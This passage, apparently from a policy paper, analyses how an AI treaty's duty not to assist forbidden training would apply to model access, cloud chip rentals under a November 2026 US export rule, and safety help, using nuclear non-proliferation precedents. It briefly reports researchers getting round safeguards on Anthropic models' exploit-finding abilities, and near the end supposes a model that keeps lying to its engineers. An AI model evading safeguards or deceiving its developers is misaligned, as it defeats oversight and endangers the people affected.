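The Commerce Department departed from that view on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order followed reports that researchers had found a way round the safeguards on the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreign users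 at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

The order's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown points out that it did not identify any controlled item whose development, production or use required the models, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Anthropic has since released a later Fable model for general use, so a worldwide ban on foreign access did not become the norm.

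The word "assist" covers services, so treaty drafters would not need to stretch the word "export" in this way. They would have to decide what a model provider must do. The provider could check the identity of customers who use a model heavily for AI research, and refuse those linked to forbidden projects. Or it could train the model to decline questions about Banned Research from anyone. Refusing everyone fits the MIRI draft better and does not require identity checks. But the model would have to recognise Banned Research from a question about an ordinary-looking error message, which the human consultant could do only after reading the logs.

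Neither measure works on a model whose weights are public. The foreign developer runs its own copy, so the company that released the model is not involved when the developer asks it a question. If that company assisted anyone, it did so by publishing the weights.

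## Renting computing power to foreign developers

A foreign developer can download a model's weights and hire a good consultant but still lack the chips to train a large model. A Chinese company needs an export licence to buy advanced American chips, but it has usually needed only a contract and a login to rent them. The customer sends its program and data to a data centre, perhaps on another continent. The chips there run the program, and the customer downloads the finished weights.

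Renting out chips for a training run has been much harder to deal with under export law than it seems under a treaty that forbids assisting runs above a cap. The run can't happen without chips, so renting them out seems to be a clear case of assistance.

### Why renting was not an export

American export law applies when a controlled item leaves the country or when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner. In a rental, the chip stays in its rack, and the customer receives nothing on the control list unless the provider also hands over a controlled program or explains how the chip is made.

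BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was a service that the export regulations did not cover, and it reaffirmed this view in 2014, as Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

That mattered little until the United States began to control AI chips. The rules came to require a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even to its office in Singapore, but that office could rent thousands of the same chips from a nearby data centre without one. Malaysia became an important location for this business. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities are investigating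 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which would be an offence regardless of the law on renting.

Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on the AI industry, argues in *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (2026) that the Malaysian route was mostly a system the American government chose for good reasons. But officials had already begun to treat remote access as a risk. In January 2026 BIS set conditions for licensing some advanced chips for export to China, including that the recipient screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). A buyer in China therefore had to check who logged in to its licensed chips, while a company in Malaysia could rent computing power to Chinese customers without a licence for the service.

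### Attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Most rentals could have continued, but the government would have learned who was renting, which it often did not know. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty, and no final rule appears to have followed.

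In 2025 Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would take the more direct approach of extending export controls to remote access itself. Lawler told Congress that controls on physical exports let China reach American technology through the cloud. The House has passed the bill. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, addressed the same problem in June 2026.

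Neither bill was law when BIS acted in November. On 4 December, *No Red Flags*, by the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), still listed the Remote Access Security Act as pending legislation. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills that have not passed both chambers by then lapse, so supporters may have to reintroduce them.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS found a way to restrict rentals without new legislation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It adds section 744.24 to the export regulations, which requires a licence when four things are true:

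1. Someone exports advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, from the United States, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
2. The chips are for a data centre that will provide access, directly or indirectly, to a "significant" amount of computing power, which means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP) added up across the chips.
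3. The access is for a company that has its headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent does. The embargoed countries number more than twenty and include China, Russia and Iran.
4. Whoever supplies or transfers the chips knows this at the time.

A Taiwanese manufacturer that ships 2,000 H100s to an operator in Japan needs a licence if it knows the operator has agreed to rent half of them to a laboratory in Beijing. As with the rule on consultants, knowledge includes being aware that such an agreement is highly probable. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

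If the operator takes on its Beijing customer a year after delivery, the manufacturer has done nothing wrong. But the operator now needs a licence, because the rule covers a change of use as well as a shipment. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export, for example because it bought the chips second-hand. Building the chips into a foreign machine does not remove the licence requirement. Foreign products with a small enough share of American content are normally exempt from American export rules, but section 744.24 allows no such exception.

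The rule requires a licence to supply the chips or change their use, and renting them out matters only because it is the use in question. Some news summaries have blurred this. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), for instance, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without entirely abandoning it. The rule does not ban renting to Chinese companies outright, since BIS will consider applications case by case.

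The control depends on chips moving into or within foreign territory, so it leaves out some rentals that would give a Chinese developer the same help. It does not cover a data centre full of Chinese-designed chips with no American connection. It apparently does not cover one in the United States either, because a chip sold in California and installed in Virginia is never exported. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still lawfully build data centres on American soil and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap, because it would regulate access to the chips rather than their shipment.

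The rule also counts "linked" data centres as one, meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data to operate as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by putting 500 chips in each of four connected buildings. The rule is less clear about how to count customers. Its introduction refers in one place to "an entity" and in another to "companies". If operators must add up all their Chinese customers, ten start-ups renting 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, though each is far below it. Morrison Foerster already suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

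Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media companies show their users, are exempt. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. That may be true, but the same chips can train a recommender and a language model on the same day, so a provider that relies on the exemption needs some way to tell which its customer is training.

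Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS threatens to restrict later deliveries because the chips are already in place.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). American cloud companies can therefore keep building in Malaysia more easily than local ones, though section 744.24 still applies if they rent to Chinese customers.

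### What the threshold allows

One H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so 757 of them have a combined TPP just under 12,000,000, and 758 exceed it. How much training could a customer do with 757?

At 16-bit precision, each chip performs up to 990 trillion operations a second. Real training runs waste much of this while chips wait for data or for each other, and 40 percent of peak is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job. The group then performs

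757 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second.

At that speed, 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's limit for a whole training run, take about 3.3 million seconds, or 39 days. A Chinese company could rent that much computing power for about $1.4 million, at $2 per chip-hour, and neither it nor the provider would need a licence under section 744.24.

The estimate assumes that all the chips run continuously on one job. With frequent failures, utilisation might fall to 30 percent and the run would take 51 days. Some developers train partly in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster. TPP multiplies the number of operations by their length in bits, so the same TPP allows twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, and a run that used 8-bit arithmetic throughout would take about 19 days. Newer chips don't change the result much, because a faster chip has a higher TPP and the customer can rent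 fewer.

| Size of run | Why it matters | Time on 757 H100s at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Needs advance approval above this in the MIRI draft | 9 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | The MIRI draft's cap | 39 days |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3 | 4 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | Roughly today's largest runs | More than 10 years |

The BIS threshold is sensible for keeping Chinese companies from training advanced models, because nobody will catch up with the frontier in a run that takes a decade. A treaty with a cap a hundred times lower needs a much stricter threshold. The American threshold is 47 times the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft lets people keep undeclared.

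A threshold on computing speed is also a poor measure of how much training a customer can do. A company that rents 1,500 H100s for one day exceeds the American limit, though it can perform only about 5 × 10^22 operations. Renting 700 for a year would keep it under the limit and let it perform almost 9 × 10^24, enough for eight runs at the MIRI cap. A customer might also rent 700 chips from each of three unrelated providers. Training one model across the three sites would be slow and awkward, but the sites would probably not count as linked if the providers had not joined their systems. A treaty would do better to limit the total number of operations a customer buys, which providers can calculate from their bills.

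### Objections to the rule

Some of the complaints concern how the government made the rule. An interim final rule takes effect before the public can comment, and CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) says this procedure bypasses much of normal rulemaking. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Stan quotes, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

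These objections don't show that the control is a bad idea, but a more serious one concerns past deals. BIS commented on the legal status of earlier data-centre deals with Chinese customers, in statements that Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable. Companies that rented out computing power in reliance on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to object if the agency now suggests that their business was unlawful. Morrison Foerster also expects argument over the size of the threshold and how to add up linked sites.

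The commercial effects came quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro could not deliver servers already on order, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the analysts counted $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business. It's hard to say how much of this is due to section 744.24, because the licence requirement for the five countries started on the same day and the Megaspeed affair had already made lenders and suppliers nervous.

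The governments of countries that host the data centres did not agree to the rule. Two Singaporean ministries said they were consulting affected companies and did not condone firms using ties to Singapore to get round other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Their statement did not commit them to enforcing American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and harsher chip controls. If Singapore joined a treaty, it would have a duty of its own, and inspectors could ask it directly what the companies renting out computing power there were doing.

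### Three landlords

The November rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, whereas a non-assistance duty depends on what the customer does with the chips and what the provider knows. A treaty might, for example, cap training at 10^24 FLOP and use only general verbs, such as "assist", to forbid parties from helping with larger runs.

An operator in a member state rents 10,000 H100s to a laboratory in a non-party state. The laboratory has announced a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which the chips can finish in about a month. The operator has assisted the laboratory because its contribution is plainly significant and it knows what the run is for. If the operator is private, its government is in breach only if it neglected a duty to prevent such help.

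A state is more exposed if it licenses rentals, because a ministry that reads and approves an operator's application performs an official act knowing what the customer plans. If the United States joined such a treaty and kept its case-by-case system, every licence for a large foreign training run would have to meet the treaty's test as well as the American one.

Now suppose the operator rents out 2,000 H100s for thirty days to a company that says it serves a chatbot to the public, but the company secretly uses them to train a model above the cap. The operator contributes just as much to the forbidden run, but has not assisted it, because the operator doesn't know about it. The operator would have assisted it if the operator had deliberately avoided finding out and the treaty had adopted the American rule against doing so.

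Unlike a teacher or a consultant, a computing provider can use its bills to work out the most computing a customer could have done. Even at full speed, a 16-bit run that reaches the cap of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours. A customer that bought 50,000 can't have reached the cap on those chips, even with 8-bit arithmetic. The customer in the example bought 1.44 million. That doesn't prove a breach, since a popular chatbot also uses a lot of computing power, but the provider can use such totals to decide which customers to ask about. Drafters could protect small providers by requiring them to find out what the chips were for only when a customer exceeds a fixed number of chip-hours. Someone would still need to combine providers' records, because a customer could buy a little from each of many providers.

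An operator might rent 5,000 chips to a reseller, which divides them among customers whose names the operator never sees. If the reseller knows that a customer is doing a forbidden run, the reseller has assisted it and the operator has not. If the reseller is in a non-party state, the treaty doesn't bind anyone who knows about the run. BIS addressed this problem by covering "indirect" access and considering the customer's ultimate parent company, and the 2024 proposal would have made foreign resellers check identities. A treaty could require operators to refuse any reseller that won't disclose its customers. Some honest resellers would lose business because they would want to keep their valuable customer lists private, but without such a rule every secret project would use a reseller.

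The following rentals show how far the American rule and a non-assistance duty differ. In each one the landlord knows the facts.

| Rental | Section 744.24 | Treaty with general verbs and a cap of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s in Japan to a Chinese laboratory for a run of 10^25 FLOP | Licence needed | Assistance |
| The same chips to a French laboratory for the same run | No licence | Assistance |
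| 10,000 H100s in Virginia to a Chinese laboratory for the same run | No licence | Assistance |
| 700 H100s in Japan to a Chinese laboratory for a year-long run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP | No licence | Assistance |
| 10,000 H100s in Japan to a Chinese laboratory for medical models, all below the cap | Licence needed | Not assistance |

A government that relied on section 744.24 to meet its treaty duty would therefore get four of the five cases wrong. It would miss three forbidden runs and, in one case, require a licence for permitted work. The MIRI draft would match the right-hand column if the work were Banned Research and renting counted as providing chips.

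### Denying chips or watching them

The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI bans assistance, but their commentary would let customers in non-party countries keep renting chips in member states, as long as the chips are monitored. They add that the parties could ban this access later.

Countries that refuse to join can still rent computing power because a rented chip is much easier to monitor than one the customer owns. It sits in a building that inspectors can visit. The provider knows how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and can switch them off in the middle of a run. A non-party that can rent what it needs for weather forecasts and medical research also has less reason to smuggle chips or pay for its own factories, which would give it chips that no outsider could inspect or switch off.

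The BIS rule, by contrast, is meant to "undermine the ability" of Chinese companies to train advanced models, in the belief that such models could help with weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. A Chinese training run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP on rented chips is a small setback to that aim, even if American inspectors watch all of it. A treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit the same run, and renting the chips would serve the treaty's purpose by keeping the run where people could see it.

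Which policy works better depends largely on whether refused customers can get chips elsewhere. If they can't, refusal slows them down. There is evidence that many Chinese companies can. Nanos and colleagues claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that equals about a million H100s, or about 1,400 times the rental threshold.

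Their public evidence is suggestive but doesn't prove that figure. China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China. Much of that gap could arise because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first sent them. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence, which the analysts distinguish by price. Servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones. The analysts also sell data on this market and keep much of it private. But even if they have overestimated by a factor of ten, China has around 100,000 H100s' worth of chips that no foreign cloud provider can switch off.

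According to AIAIAI.FYI, analysts expect Chinese laboratories to respond to the November rule by training models at home and using foreign data centres for inference (the everyday running of finished models). This would be the opposite of what a treaty capping training needs, because the training runs that inspectors most need to see would move to China, where inspectors have the least access.

Monitored rental has weaknesses too. A non-party could do its permitted work on rented chips and keep its own chips for a forbidden run. Moynihan doubts that help counts as assistance if it only frees up the recipient's resources, so the provider's state might stay within the law while making the forbidden run easier. The customer's engineers would also gain experience with large clusters, which they could later use on their own hardware. A provider that checks its records every quarter could miss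 an entire 39-day run, and switching off the chips is too late once the customer has downloaded the weights.

Monitoring would also have to distinguish training from other work, and customers will resist showing their code to a foreign provider. Counting chip-hours avoids most of that conflict for small customers, but a large customer, such as a company that serves a chatbot to millions of people, would exceed any sensible allowance every day. Inspectors would then need some way to check that it was not also training models.

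The MIRI team seems right that a treaty should start with monitored access and keep a ban in reserve. Parties could then threaten to stop renting chips to a country whose developers cheated, which would deter cheating somewhat as long as those developers still relied on rented chips. Banning rentals from the start would give up that leverage and push the developers to find their own supply. The argument is much weaker for customers that already have plenty of chips, as the leading Chinese laboratories may, because they would lose little if they could no longer rent.

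## Peaceful cooperation, safety help and indirect assistance

States that gave up nuclear, chemical or biological weapons received in return, among other things, a promise of help with peaceful uses of the same science. Renting monitored chips to countries outside an AI treaty would be a similar offer. Such help is hard to reconcile with a duty not to assist, because much of what a civilian programme needs is also useful to a forbidden one.

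### The promises to share

Article IV of the NPT protects the parties' "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they respect Articles I and II. The parties also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" (UNODA, *Text of the Treaty*), which covers most of what an export-control officer might withhold.

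Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention repeats the promise of the "fullest possible exchange" for peaceful uses of biology. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by barring parties from restricting one another's peaceful trade in chemicals and chemical knowledge in ways incompatible with the convention. It also requires them to review their trade rules to make them consistent with the convention.

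On paper, these promises don't conflict with the assistance clauses, which cover only help with something forbidden. In practice, they can conflict when a supplier can't tell what the recipient intends. Nuclear fuel is the standard example. A country can enrich uranium (raise the share of the isotope that splits easily) to run power stations or to make a bomb, and it can reprocess spent fuel to extract plutonium for either purpose.

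Many developing countries read Article IV as protecting all of this. They have publicly opposed giving up enrichment and reprocessing (Carnegie Endowment, 2013), and Iran claims a right to enrich (Pandey, 2026). The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing "Rights" Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* argues instead that the right exists only in conformity with Articles I and II. In a 1995 conference decision, the parties added that countries must also exercise the right in conformity with Article III, on inspections.

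Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't mention enrichment, so its wording alone doesn't settle whether countries have a right to enrich uranium. But a supplier can accept that a country has this right and still refuse to sell it centrifuges, because the treaty only requires "the fullest possible exchange".

In practice, suppliers decide case by case. The United States long tried to limit the spread of uranium enrichment, and in 2009 the United Arab Emirates volunteered for the strictest safeguards in return for a nuclear power plant, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi nuclear deal would set a dangerous new proliferation precedent*. On 22 July 2026 the White House announced that it had approved an agreement to provide Saudi Arabia with enrichment for its civilian programme. The Washington Examiner's *A Saudi nuclear deal worth making* argues that the deal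 could serve American interests under the right conditions.

The chemical and biological weapons treaties have led to a similar dispute over the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate export controls on chemicals, germs and related equipment. Iran, Cuba and others have complained that its members withhold goods from treaty parties in good standing. The members reply that they license exports to keep their promise not to assist. Both can be right, because refusing only suspicious buyers is consistent with the promise to share, while refusing whole regions probably isn't.

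### The reactor from Canada

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor that started up in 1960. The United States supplied the heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. India promised both suppliers that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, but neither obtained a right to international inspections. Reactors of this type are good at producing plutonium for weapons, and by the mid-1960s India had a plant that could extract it.

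On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS. The government called it a peaceful explosion. According to a volume from the National Academies, India apparently discontinued active weapons work afterwards. The label was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the American and Soviet governments had both studied using nuclear explosions to dig canals and do similar work. Because a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, the NPT covers "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, but India had not joined it. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would not accept any explosion as peaceful.

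Canada did not breach a non-assistance duty. The NPT did not exist in 1956, and its Article I binds only the five nuclear-weapon states anyway. Canada also did not know what India would do with the plutonium 18 years later. The condition attached to the gift failed because it did not define "peaceful" and nobody had a right to check compliance. A cloud contract that limited rented chips to "beneficial research" would have the same two faults.

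The suppliers who formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after the test dealt with both. The guidelines they published in 1978 required recipients to accept inspections and promise not to use the exports for any nuclear explosion, even one described as peaceful. They also called for restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1992 members made most nuclear exports conditional on inspections of all the recipient's nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself.

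### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

Political scientists have tried to find out whether India's case is typical. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk. He concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is free of proliferation risk.

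Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied only "sensitive assistance", meaning help with designing or building a weapon, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or help with enrichment or reprocessing plants. He left out scientific exchanges and reactors. Twelve countries received sensitive assistance between 1945 and 2000, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) were among the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons in that period.

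His data have 5,901 entries, one per country per year. He used a hazard model to estimate how much each factor multiplies the risk that a country gets the bomb in a given year. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors, he found that sensitive assistance raised that risk by 711 percent, to about eight times its previous level. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, it raised the risk by 338 percent. When he compared recipients only with similar countries that had received no such help, the estimated increase was more than 1,200 percent.

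These effects are large, but the estimates are imprecise. Kroenig's standard error for the 711 percent figure implies a 95 percent interval of about 2.3 to 28 times the risk. Only three recipients succeeded, so even that interval may be too narrow. His historical cases are more persuasive than the percentages. France built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and let its observers attend French tests. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until an enrichment plant was fully working.

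Fuhrmann treats CIRUS as peaceful help that led to a bomb, and uses India as a case study. Kroenig doesn't include India among his twelve recipients of sensitive assistance, so in his data India got the bomb without it.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in *Correspondence*. A basic difficulty with his approach is that governments choose whether to sign agreements. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to seek civilian help, so the agreement may be a result of its plans rather than a cause. Counting agreements also gives equal weight to one that delivered a reactor and one that delivered nothing. Kroenig's study has the first problem too, since France knew what Israel wanted. Comparing similar countries helps only if they were equally eager for a bomb, and nobody can measure that directly.

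*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) studied technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) lists that article among those that link nuclear help to weapons, in this case help with making and processing nuclear fuel.

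Miller asked whether countries that run or build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and found no significant difference. Among countries that had weapons programmes, those with power stations were not significantly more likely to succeed either. He accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but suggests that political effects offset this. Foreign contractors and inspectors visit the sites, so a secret weapons project is easier to detect, and a country that depends on foreign fuel and parts has more to lose from sanctions.

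| Study | What it measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements, 1950–2000 | Higher risk of starting a weapons programme and of getting the bomb |
| Kroenig | Help with weapon design, weapons-grade material, enrichment or reprocessing, 1945–2000 | About 8 times the risk of getting the bomb, or 4.4 times among countries with weapons programmes |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical aid on nuclear fuel | Higher risk |
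| Miller | Having a nuclear power programme | No significant difference |

The studies measured different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Help with enrichment and reprocessing probably spreads weapons, since it provides the hardest ingredient to get. The case against ordinary reactors is much weaker, at least where inspectors have access. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* found in 2014 that no country with full inspections and a good record at the IAEA had used declared facilities to make weapons material. This finding is reassuring but partly circular, because a country caught doing so would lose its good record.

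### What carries over to AI

Kroenig's percentages don't apply to AI. They describe a few states that took years or decades to build a recognisable object, whereas an AI developer might exceed a treaty's cap in a month.

Kroenig's distinction between sensitive and ordinary help applies only partly to AI. Nuclear technology has a bottleneck, the production of weapons-grade material, and suppliers can withhold help with that while still selling reactors and medical isotopes. The closest equivalents in AI are large clusters of chips and unpublished recipes for very large training runs. But a team that trains a medical model can use the same chips, software and many of the same skills to train a general one, so a larger share of ordinary AI help is sensitive in Kroenig's sense.

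Some help is still fairly safe. The MIRI draft does not restrict application-specific research, so a member state could help a non-party with a model that reads X-rays. Sharing a labelled set of X-rays, or a finished model that only reads them, would contribute little to a frontier project, but lending the engineers who ran the computing cluster might contribute a lot.

Miller's argument about visibility is the most useful for treaty drafters, because it suggests that help can make a forbidden project harder to hide if the helper gets access in return. Monitored rental and joint research centres with foreign staff provide that access, but posting a dataset online doesn't. His evidence for these political effects is preliminary, though, and the effects depend on inspectors and sanctions that don't yet exist for AI.

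An AI treaty will probably need to offer something similar. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting reluctant countries with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This resembles the bargain in Article IV, except that the coalition could presumably withhold the benefits from a country it distrusted. Drafters should be wary of copying the phrase "fullest possible exchange", since a party could use it to demand general training methods by calling them peaceful. A list of what members will share, such as medical models and monitored computing time, would leave less room for dispute.

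### Fuel for India and chips for a chatbot

Help with a permitted project can free resources for a forbidden one. That argument played a large part in the American debate over nuclear trade with India. In 2005 the two governments announced that they would resume civilian nuclear cooperation, although India had nuclear weapons and had not joined the NPT. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors, but not the other eight. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection.

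Critics pointed out that India was mining too little uranium to supply both its power stations and its weapons programme. If foreign suppliers fuelled the inspected reactors, India could use more of its own uranium for bombs without diverting any of the imported fuel. The critics considered supplying this fuel a breach of Article I of the NPT, since India counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty despite having nuclear weapons. In a newspaper article in December 2005, K. Subrahmanyam, a prominent Indian strategist, had recommended using imported fuel to free domestic uranium for weapons.

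Ashley Tellis, who had advised the American government on the agreement, replied in *Atoms for War?* (2006) that India had enough uranium in the ground for any arsenal it was likely to want. The shortage came from too little mining and milling, which India could fix. If it had to choose in the meantime, it could put weapons first and run its power stations below capacity. On that view, imported fuel would mostly provide electricity.

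Congress approved the cooperation but, because of this worry, required regular reports on India's uranium and on whether imported fuel was affecting its weapons production. The requirement was sensible because the disagreement was largely about facts. The imports added a good deal to the arsenal if India gave electricity priority in using its own uranium, but little if it would have given weapons priority anyway.

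Chips raise the same problem more sharply. Suppose a developer in a non-party state owns 5,000 H100s. It runs a public chatbot on 4,000 of them and uses the other 1,000 to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the treaty's cap. At 40 percent of peak speed, the training run will take about 292 days. A cloud company in a member state then rents the developer 4,000 H100s for the chatbot, and the company's monitors confirm that nothing else runs on them. The developer moves the 4,000 chips it had used for the chatbot to the training run, which now takes 58 days.

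The rental has saved the forbidden project almost eight months without being used for any of the training. Chips are also easier to redirect than uranium. Engineers can often switch them from answering users to training within a day, while uranium has to pass through a reactor and a reprocessing plant to yield plutonium for a bomb.

Whether the rental assists the training run depends partly on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have shut the chatbot down to make room for training, the run would have happened anyway, and the rental only kept the chatbot going. But many developers would hesitate to drop a service with millions of paying users. If the developer would have kept the chatbot, the rental's contribution to the run seems significant by any ordinary standard.

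Under general international law, the cloud company's government could cite Moynihan, who doubts that help counts as assistance if it merely frees the recipient's resources. This is a sensible limit, because selling wheat to a country frees money that it could spend on chips, and a duty that covered wheat would end most trade. Drafters could cover the chatbot rental without covering wheat by including indirect help only if what is supplied directly replaces something the forbidden project uses, the project is short of it, and the supplier knows both facts.

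A simpler solution could be modelled on the rule the nuclear suppliers adopted in 1992. A member state would allow large chip rentals to a non-party developer only if the developer also let inspectors monitor its own chips. Some developers would refuse and look for chips elsewhere.

### Locks for Pakistan's weapons

Safety help raises a different difficulty because the helper may be trying to prevent a disaster. Since the early 1960s, the United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials worried that extremists might seize a Pakistani weapon and debated whether to share the locks with Pakistan.

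According to a New York Times report from November 2007, the Bush administration decided not to share nuclear weapon locks with Pakistan. Lawyers thought that sharing them might breach the NPT, and officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons. Pakistan was suspicious too, including that the locks might contain a hidden switch that let Washington disable its arsenal. The United States instead spent almost $100 million on less sensitive help, such as training, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material.

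The legal objection looks weak under the treaty's text, because Article I covers only help to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and Pakistan already had them. Fitting a lock to a finished warhead doesn't help to make it, although designing locks into a new warhead comes closer to doing so. The nuclear ban treaty would be harder to satisfy because it also forbids helping anyone to possess nuclear weapons, and a lock arguably makes possession easier to sustain.

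The practical objection is better. A government that fears theft may store warheads in pieces, as Pakistan reportedly did, which also makes a hasty launch less likely. With reliable locks, it might instead keep assembled weapons with troops in the field. Providing the locks would then reduce the danger of theft but increase the danger of war, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

American cooperation with China on nuclear safety went further than the Pakistani programme in some respects. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) defends it, arguing that an accident anywhere affects everyone and that the United States is safer when Beijing fully controls its arsenal and nuclear material. It adds that the cooperation let Americans see into China's civilian and military nuclear complex. This is Miller's point about visibility, made here by people with an interest in scientific diplomacy.

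### Sharing AI safety with a non-party

Suppose a developer outside an AI treaty is training a model far above the cap. Researchers in a member state know how to make such models less likely to deceive their users. Should the treaty let the researchers help?

There is a strong argument for allowing safety help across borders. A treaty like the MIRI draft is meant to prevent an uncontrolled superintelligence, which could kill people everywhere, including in countries that obeyed every rule. Scher and colleagues also want the halt to last until researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A ban that kept alignment researchers in different countries from talking to each other would prolong the halt and leave countries outside the treaty with worse alignment methods.

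*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), by American, Chinese and other scientists, makes a milder version of this argument. It says that some safety research gives nobody much of a competitive advantage, so rivals can share it, much as competing aircraft makers share information about accidents.

The objection to safety help is that safety methods can make models more capable. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems follow human intentions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its testers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The method helped turn language models into products people would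 pay for, and much of the money went into larger models.

That case may not be typical, but safety and capability research often overlap. *Safetywashing* (Richard Ren and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A treaty that exempted anything called safety research would give developers a reason to relabel their capability work as safety research.

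Safety help can also remove a reason to stop. A developer might pause a project because the model keeps lying to its engineers, and an adviser who fixes the problem lets the project continue. As with the locks, the help makes a given system safer but may also lead its owner to do something riskier with it.

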